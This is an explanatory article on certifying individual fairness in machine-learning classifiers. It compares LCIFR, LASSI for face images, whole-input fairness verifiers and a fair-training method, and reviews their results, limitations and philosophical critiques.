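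The models were small, with encoders that had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons and produced 20 latent coordinates, and logistic regression for the consumer. Certification took 0.02 to 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. The table gives results for the combined rule, which lets one or more categorical attributes change freely and numerical attributes vary by up to 0.3. Each pair of figures compares a model trained with γ = 0 to one trained with LCIFR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The certified rates cover all test cases, including those the model got wrong.

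| Dataset | Certified (%) | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Share of the commoner label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 47.5 → 97.6 | 83.3 → 81.3 | 74.7 → 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Compas | 30.9 → 75.6 | 65.6 → 63.7 | 64.9 → 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Crime | 6.2 → 63.3 | 84.4 → 81.5 | 84.4 → 81.7 | 50.4 |
| German | 68.0 → 95.5 | 76.0 → 70.0 | 69.2 → 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Health | 24.7 → 97.3 | 80.7 → 80.7 | 77.2 → 76.5 | 68.0 |
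| Law School | 11.6 → 28.9 | 84.4 → 84.5 | 76.1 → 75.5 | 73.7 |

The results were strongest on Health, where nearly every patient received a certificate and accuracy did not change. Certification rates on Law School stayed low, at 28.9% under the combined rule and 51.1% when only race and gender could vary. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the small γ of 0.1 they used there, which enforced the rule only weakly.

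A larger encoder, with 200 hidden neurons and 200 latent coordinates, took much longer to analyse exactly. On Adult, with only the numerical attributes allowed to vary, the exact method certified 92.6% of people in 31.9 seconds each. Replacing the MILP with a linear program, which doesn't require whole numbers, certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds each. Images need even larger encoders, and Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues later developed a method for images in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*.

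### When a high rate means little

On German credit, LCIFR certified 95.5% of people, but its accuracy of 70.0% was below the 71.0% that a model would get by classifying everyone as a good risk. The test set had 200 people, 142 of them good risks. Together with the balanced accuracy of 49.8%, these numbers imply that the model classified 196 people as good risks and correctly identified only one of the 58 bad risks. A model that gives nearly everyone the same decision satisfies almost any rule trivially, so the certificates are valid but are little evidence of how well the method works. The widely used original dataset also contains severe coding errors, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version.

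In a test of whether one representation can serve several purposes, certified rates again rose as predictions became less informative. The producer trained an encoder on the Health data to predict mortality and to keep enough information to reconstruct the original attributes. Consumers then used it to predict five groups of medical conditions that the producer had left out of training. The certified rates were 86.1%, 93.6%, 93.7%, 97.1% and 98.4%, while the balanced accuracies for the same tasks were 70.8%, 68.5%, 66.0%, 58.9% and 56.0%. Ranking the tasks by certified rate alone would therefore put the least informative predictions first. For the task with the highest certified rate, plain accuracy was 72.4%, just below the 72.5% that always answering "no" would achieve. The representation did transfer to the other four tasks, where accuracy exceeded the share of the more common label.

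Ruoss and colleagues report balanced accuracy because they recognise that trivial answers can raise the certified rate. On Health and Crime, balanced accuracy fell by less than three points while the certified rate rose by more than 55 points, so trivial answers cannot explain those gains.

### Deleting the sensitive column

Some rules treat two people as similar if they differ only in a category such as gender. LCIFR certified all test cases under such rules on Adult, Compas, Crime and German. The producer could satisfy these rules much more simply by deleting the gender column, because two people who differ only in gender would then look identical and any classifier would treat them alike. On Law School, deleting race and gender would guarantee a certified rate of 100%, compared with LCIFR's 51.1%, though accuracy might fall.

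Deleting the sensitive attribute leaves correlated attributes in place. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns. The models' AUC was 0.93 for gender in the Adult dataset and 0.69 for race in Compas. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Dwork and colleagues cite an earlier study that inferred men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends' orientation.

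A certificate under the gender rule has the same gap. It covers only pairs of a woman and a man who match in every other column, including the columns that reveal gender. A classifier can therefore satisfy the rule while disadvantaging people in an occupation that mostly women hold, because the rule never compares them with people in other occupations. A regulator who wants to cover this case has to let occupation vary too, which may remove information that the decision legitimately needs.

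LCIFR is more useful for rules that can't be satisfied by deleting an attribute such as race. Deleting race isn't enough when the rule also counts people with slightly different incomes as similar. For the rule based on ranks within racial groups, deleting race can even hurt, because a classifier that uses grades then can't determine which grades correspond to the same rank. LCIFR raised the certified rate for that rule from 56.5% to 76.9%, with accuracy unchanged at 84.2%.

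### Objections and safeguards

A reviewer of Ruoss and colleagues' paper pointed out that LCIFR has a practical disadvantage compared with representations designed for group fairness, which let consumers train classifiers however they like. LCIFR's consumer has to train for robustness, so that the classifier withstands changes of up to δ in the latent representation. Ruoss and colleagues found that, for logistic regression, robust training raised the certified rate by at most about 7 percentage points. For a network with two hidden layers on the Health data, it raised the rate from 34% to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A consumer who ignores fairness can therefore still get many certificates with a simple classifier, but is much less likely to with a flexible one.

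Another reviewer objected that the experiments compared LCIFR only with the authors' own baseline. Ruoss and colleagues replied that other methods for fair representations either don't place similar people close together or use components that existing tools can't certify efficiently. The committee accepted the paper and encouraged them to add more baselines, but the published version has only the original one. Certified rates would be a poor basis for comparison if the other methods can't be certified at all, but a search for counterexamples could have tested all the methods in the same way. Without such a search, the experiments don't show whether LCIFR treats similar people more consistently than the other methods do.

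According to the paper, treating everyone equally badly satisfies individual fairness, and even a careful regulator may build unconscious biases into the similarity rule. The paper also notes that a dishonest producer can defeat the scheme, for instance by ignoring the rule when training the encoder and then reporting an ε that is too small. The consumer's proof would then be valid, but only for a ball too small to cover everyone the rule counts as similar. The consumer couldn't notice the error without the encoder, the rule and the original data. Someone with access to all three, such as the regulator, would have to check the producer's half of the proof.

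## Extending fairness certificates to face images and to all possible inputs

LCIFR's rules compare named columns, such as age or occupation, which photographs don't have. To handle images, Vechev's group developed LASSI, which Peychev and colleagues published in 2022. Each LCIFR certificate also covers only one person and everyone similar to that person. Other groups have worked on proving fairness for every possible input at once.

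### Similar faces as a line segment

A data regulator might want a classifier to give the same answer for a face whatever its skin tone. Changing skin tone alters pixels across most of the face, so LASSI defines similarity through Glow, a generative model (a neural network that learns to produce images like those in its training set). Glow's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns that code back into exactly the same image.

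Directions in the space of codes correspond roughly to visible features. To find the direction for pale skin, Peychev and colleagues average the codes of the training images labelled as showing pale skin, average the codes of the others, and subtract. The result is a vector a. If a face has the code z, the faces similar to it have the codes

z + t·a, where −T ≤ t ≤ T.

These codes form a line segment, but in pixel space the same faces trace a complicated curve, much as a rotating digit does. The regulator chooses Glow, the vector a and the limit T, so the similarity rule now includes a neural network and people can no longer read it as a formula.

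### Comparing the spread with the safe radius

The data producer trains a second network, R, to turn the code into a latent representation. For each training image, the producer samples ten codes from the segment and penalises the largest distance between their representations and the original's. As in LCIFR, another loss keeps the representation useful for prediction. Mixed-integer linear programming would be far too slow for networks of this size, so LASSI obtains both halves of its certificate by adding random noise.

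The producer's half uses center smoothing, a method by Kumar and Goldstein. It adds noise to the position t, computes R at 10,000 noisy points, and outputs r, the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the results. Starting from another position on the segment shifts the cloud of noisy points, but the two clouds still overlap, so a large enough ball around r must contain more than half of the new results. The new position's own ball contains at least half of them, so the two balls overlap, which limits the distance between their centres. The procedure returns a bound d_cs on this distance, so the smoothed representation of every face on the segment lies within d_cs of r.

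The data consumer then applies randomized smoothing to the classifier. It adds noise with standard deviation σ to r 100,000 times and takes the most frequent label as the answer. With two labels, if the winning one appears with probability at least p, the answer stays the same within the radius

d_rs = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With σ = 2.5, the value in the main tests, p = 0.99 gives a radius of about 5.8 and p = 0.6 a radius of about 0.6.

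If d_cs < d_rs, every similar face is mapped to a region where the classifier's answer is constant, and the person receives a certificate. Center smoothing and randomized smoothing both rely on random samples, so either can be wrong. Peychev and colleagues allow error probabilities of α_cs = 0.01 for the first and α_rs = 0.001 for the second, so a certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α_cs − α_rs = 98.9%. In 150 runs with 312 test images each, 8 certified images got a different label at one end of their segment, so their certificates were wrong. No run had more than one such image.

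### Tests on faces

Most of the tests used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The certified rates cover only 312 test images because certifying each one took up to 6 seconds. Peychev and colleagues also used 343 test images from FairFace, which contains balanced numbers of people from seven racial groups. Each pair of figures in the table compares ordinary training with LASSI.

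| Prediction | Attributes that may vary | Certified (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (CelebA) | Skin tone | 0.6 → 98.0 | 86.3 → 85.9 |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Skin tone, age, blond hair | 0.0 → 86.5 | 86.2 → 85.5 |
| Wearing earrings (CelebA) | Skin tone | 24.3 → 98.5 | 81.3 → 85.0 |
| Under or over 30 (FairFace) | Race | 5.7 → 95.0 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| Nine age groups (FairFace) | Race | 0.0 → 65.9 | 42.2 → 41.5 |

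For images of 128 × 128 pixels, the certified rate for smiling with varying skin tone was lower, at 70.6%.

The share of images certified as fair rose from 0.6% to 98.0%, but the model's behaviour changed less than that. Peychev and colleagues also tested the two ends of each segment. The ordinary model gave both ends the same label as the original for 78.4% of the images, and LASSI raised that share to 99.6%. Most of the newly certified images had therefore been neither certified nor shown to be treated unfairly before.

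The certified rate under ordinary training also depends on how the regulator finds the direction for skin tone. In celebrity photographs, pale skin may correlate with other features, and a difference of averages would include those too. When Peychev and colleagues used the direction in which a linear classifier best separates pale faces from others, ordinary training reached a certified rate of 34.0%. With a third method, which corrects for correlations between skin tone and smiling, the rate was 89.0%. The segments also differed in length, so correlated features may not explain the whole gap.

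### From Glow's images to real ones

A LASSI certificate covers the images that Glow generates along the segment. CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones, so it can't be used to check whether the segment matches real variation in skin tone. Peychev and colleagues therefore used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn objects for which every true variation is available.

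The task was to predict which of ten colours an object had, regardless of which of 15 orientations it was in. To create a bias, the researchers kept only training images that showed half of the colours in one range of orientations and the other half in another. On 300 test images, an ordinary model then predicted the colour correctly for 32.0%, and its prediction changed with the object's orientation for 69.3%. With LASSI, accuracy was 100% and the certified rate was 81.3%. The prediction changed with orientation for only one image (0.3%), and LASSI certified neither that image nor any other view of the same object.

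The certificates thus agreed with the true images, but only one image was treated unfairly, so the test was unlikely to expose a wrong certificate. Faces also vary in more ways than drawn shapes. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the segment may leave out faces a person would consider similar, and that Glow may reproduce biases in its training images.

### One person or every possible input

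LCIFR and LASSI both start from a particular person. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, want a guarantee for everyone. They divide a person's data into non-sensitive attributes x and sensitive attributes s, such as race or gender, and call a network f fair if

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every possible x and all sensitive values s₁ and s₂.

A verifier for norm balls cannot prove fairness for all possible inputs by using one ball large enough to contain everyone. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) explain why with a small hiring network that uses interview score, gender and years of experience. Among applicants with five years' experience, a woman and a man who both score 5 succeed, and a woman and a man who both score 1 fail. The network treats both pairs fairly, but a proof for one large ball would require all four applicants to get the same answer.

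Fairness verifiers therefore compare two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the sensitive attribute. In this example, with a score of 1 and three years' experience, the woman succeeds and the man doesn't. One such pair is enough to show that the network is unfair under the definition. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should come with finite evidence of this kind.

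Trained networks rarely pass fairness verification. Zhang and Sun cite results for 25 classifiers that Biswas and Rajan checked in *Fairify* (2022). With 30 minutes per network, the Fairify verifier proved none of them fair, found counterexamples for 19 and left 6 undecided. When Biswas and Rajan gave those 6 an hour each and divided the inputs more finely, they found counterexamples for 3 more.

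A single verdict for a whole network hides large differences between networks. Fairify divided the inputs of the German credit networks into 201 regions and found counterexamples in 2 regions for one network and 195 for another, yet both count as unfair. Some counterexamples describe unlikely people, such as a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. Kim and colleagues' verifier, FairQuant, computes a lower bound on the share of all possible inputs that the network treats fairly. This differs from LCIFR's certified rate, which counts people in a test set, because many possible combinations of attributes may match no real person.

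### Keeping a network fair during training

Zhang and Sun start from a network that is provably fair and try to keep it fair as it learns. For each of six datasets, they set up a network with small random weights and used Fairify to prove it fair over the whole input domain, which took 2 to 38 minutes. The proofs were easy because the networks had not yet learned anything. On Adult, Compas, Health and Law School, the networks' accuracy equals the share of examples with the more common label.

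Training then uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on delicate questions, in which respondents sometimes answer at random so that no single answer gives them away. For each training example, the algorithm keeps the true sensitive value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes one of the other values at random. With two values and γ = 0, p is 1/2, so the recorded gender is a coin toss and tells the network nothing. With γ = 1.1, the algorithm keeps the true value about 75% of the time.

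Zhang and Sun argue that an update leaves a fair network fair if, for each weight, either the gradient is the same for every sensitive value or the gradients for the different values add up to zero. They look for a γ at which the second condition holds on average for the weights that don't meet the first.

This does not certify that the trained network is fair. The theorem establishes only that the network is "expected" to be fair after an update, and its proof uses an approximation that holds for very small updates. Actual training takes many larger steps on random samples, so a slight dependence on the sensitive attribute could build up. Some possible inputs may lie close enough to the decision threshold for even a slight dependence to change the decision. Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the starting networks. They tested the trained networks by changing the sensitive attribute of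 each person in the test sets, and no decision changed.

Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, accuracy fell only slightly, from 80.84% with ordinary training to 80.17%. Most of the loss came from Compas, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on Adult took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds. These times exclude the 38 minutes Fairify needed for the starting network and the time LCIFR needed to certify each person. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with deleting the sensitive column, which satisfies their definition exactly for every input and adds no training time.

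### Is LCIFR's guarantee too narrow?

Each LCIFR certificate is local. According to Zhang and Sun, it guarantees fairness only within a small distance ε of a person's non-sensitive attributes, and a large ε rarely works in practice.

The point about ε, however, does not apply to Ruoss and colleagues' method. In their main example, race may take any value, and only numerical attributes such as income have a limit, α. The producer computes ε, a latent distance, so nobody has to choose a small value for it in advance. Letting incomes differ by up to α also makes the requirement stricter. A certificate then covers everyone who differs from the applicant only in race, as Zhang and Sun's definition does for race, and also people whose incomes differ slightly.

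Zhang and Sun's comparison of the two methods has another problem. They report that, in a test of how often decisions stay the same on Law School, LCIFR scores 51.1% and ordinary training 25.6%. Both figures are identical to certified rates that Ruoss and colleagues published in 2020. Zhang and Sun conclude that LCIFR still treats 2,191 people unfairly. If the figures are certified rates, fair treatment is only unproven for those people, and LCIFR may treat some or all of them fairly.

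### Who decides which people are similar

All these certificates depend on an earlier decision about which differences between people matter. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness therefore cannot define fairness. In one example, two college applicants have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If wealth is irrelevant, the applicants are nearly identical, and it is unfair to give one a 90% chance of admission and the other 70%. But calling wealth irrelevant is a moral judgement about fair admissions, and it has to come from outside the formal condition.

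Asking people to rate similarity doesn't remove the difficulty, because their ratings can share biases that don't average out with more answers. Fleisher also doubts that every relevant value fits on one scale. Suppose a college cannot choose between a gifted musician and a gifted athlete. If they were exactly tied on a common scale, a slightly better test score for one of them would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. In such cases, no single number can express how similar two people are. LCIFR's yes-or-no rules don't require such a number, though the regulator must still decide which pairs count as similar.

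Like Ruoss and colleagues, Fleisher points out that treating everyone equally badly, for instance by rejecting every college applicant, satisfies individual fairness. He also criticises methods that require the same decision whatever a person's sensitive attributes, because they rule out affirmative action, which takes group membership into account to correct for disadvantage. Zhang and Sun's definition and a LASSI rule for skin tone both rule out affirmative action. LCIFR can allow it with a rule such as the one that compares law students by rank within their own racial group.

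Peychev and colleagues list Fleisher's objection among the limitations of LASSI and do not dispute it, but they argue that a generative model lets regulators state more meaningful rules about images than earlier methods could. They want people to inspect the faces that Glow generates, and they call for standard audits of face-recognition systems alongside the certificates. They also left gender and judgemental labels such as "attractive" out of their experiments. Fleisher wants to keep methods based on individual fairness and use them together with other ways of checking for bias.
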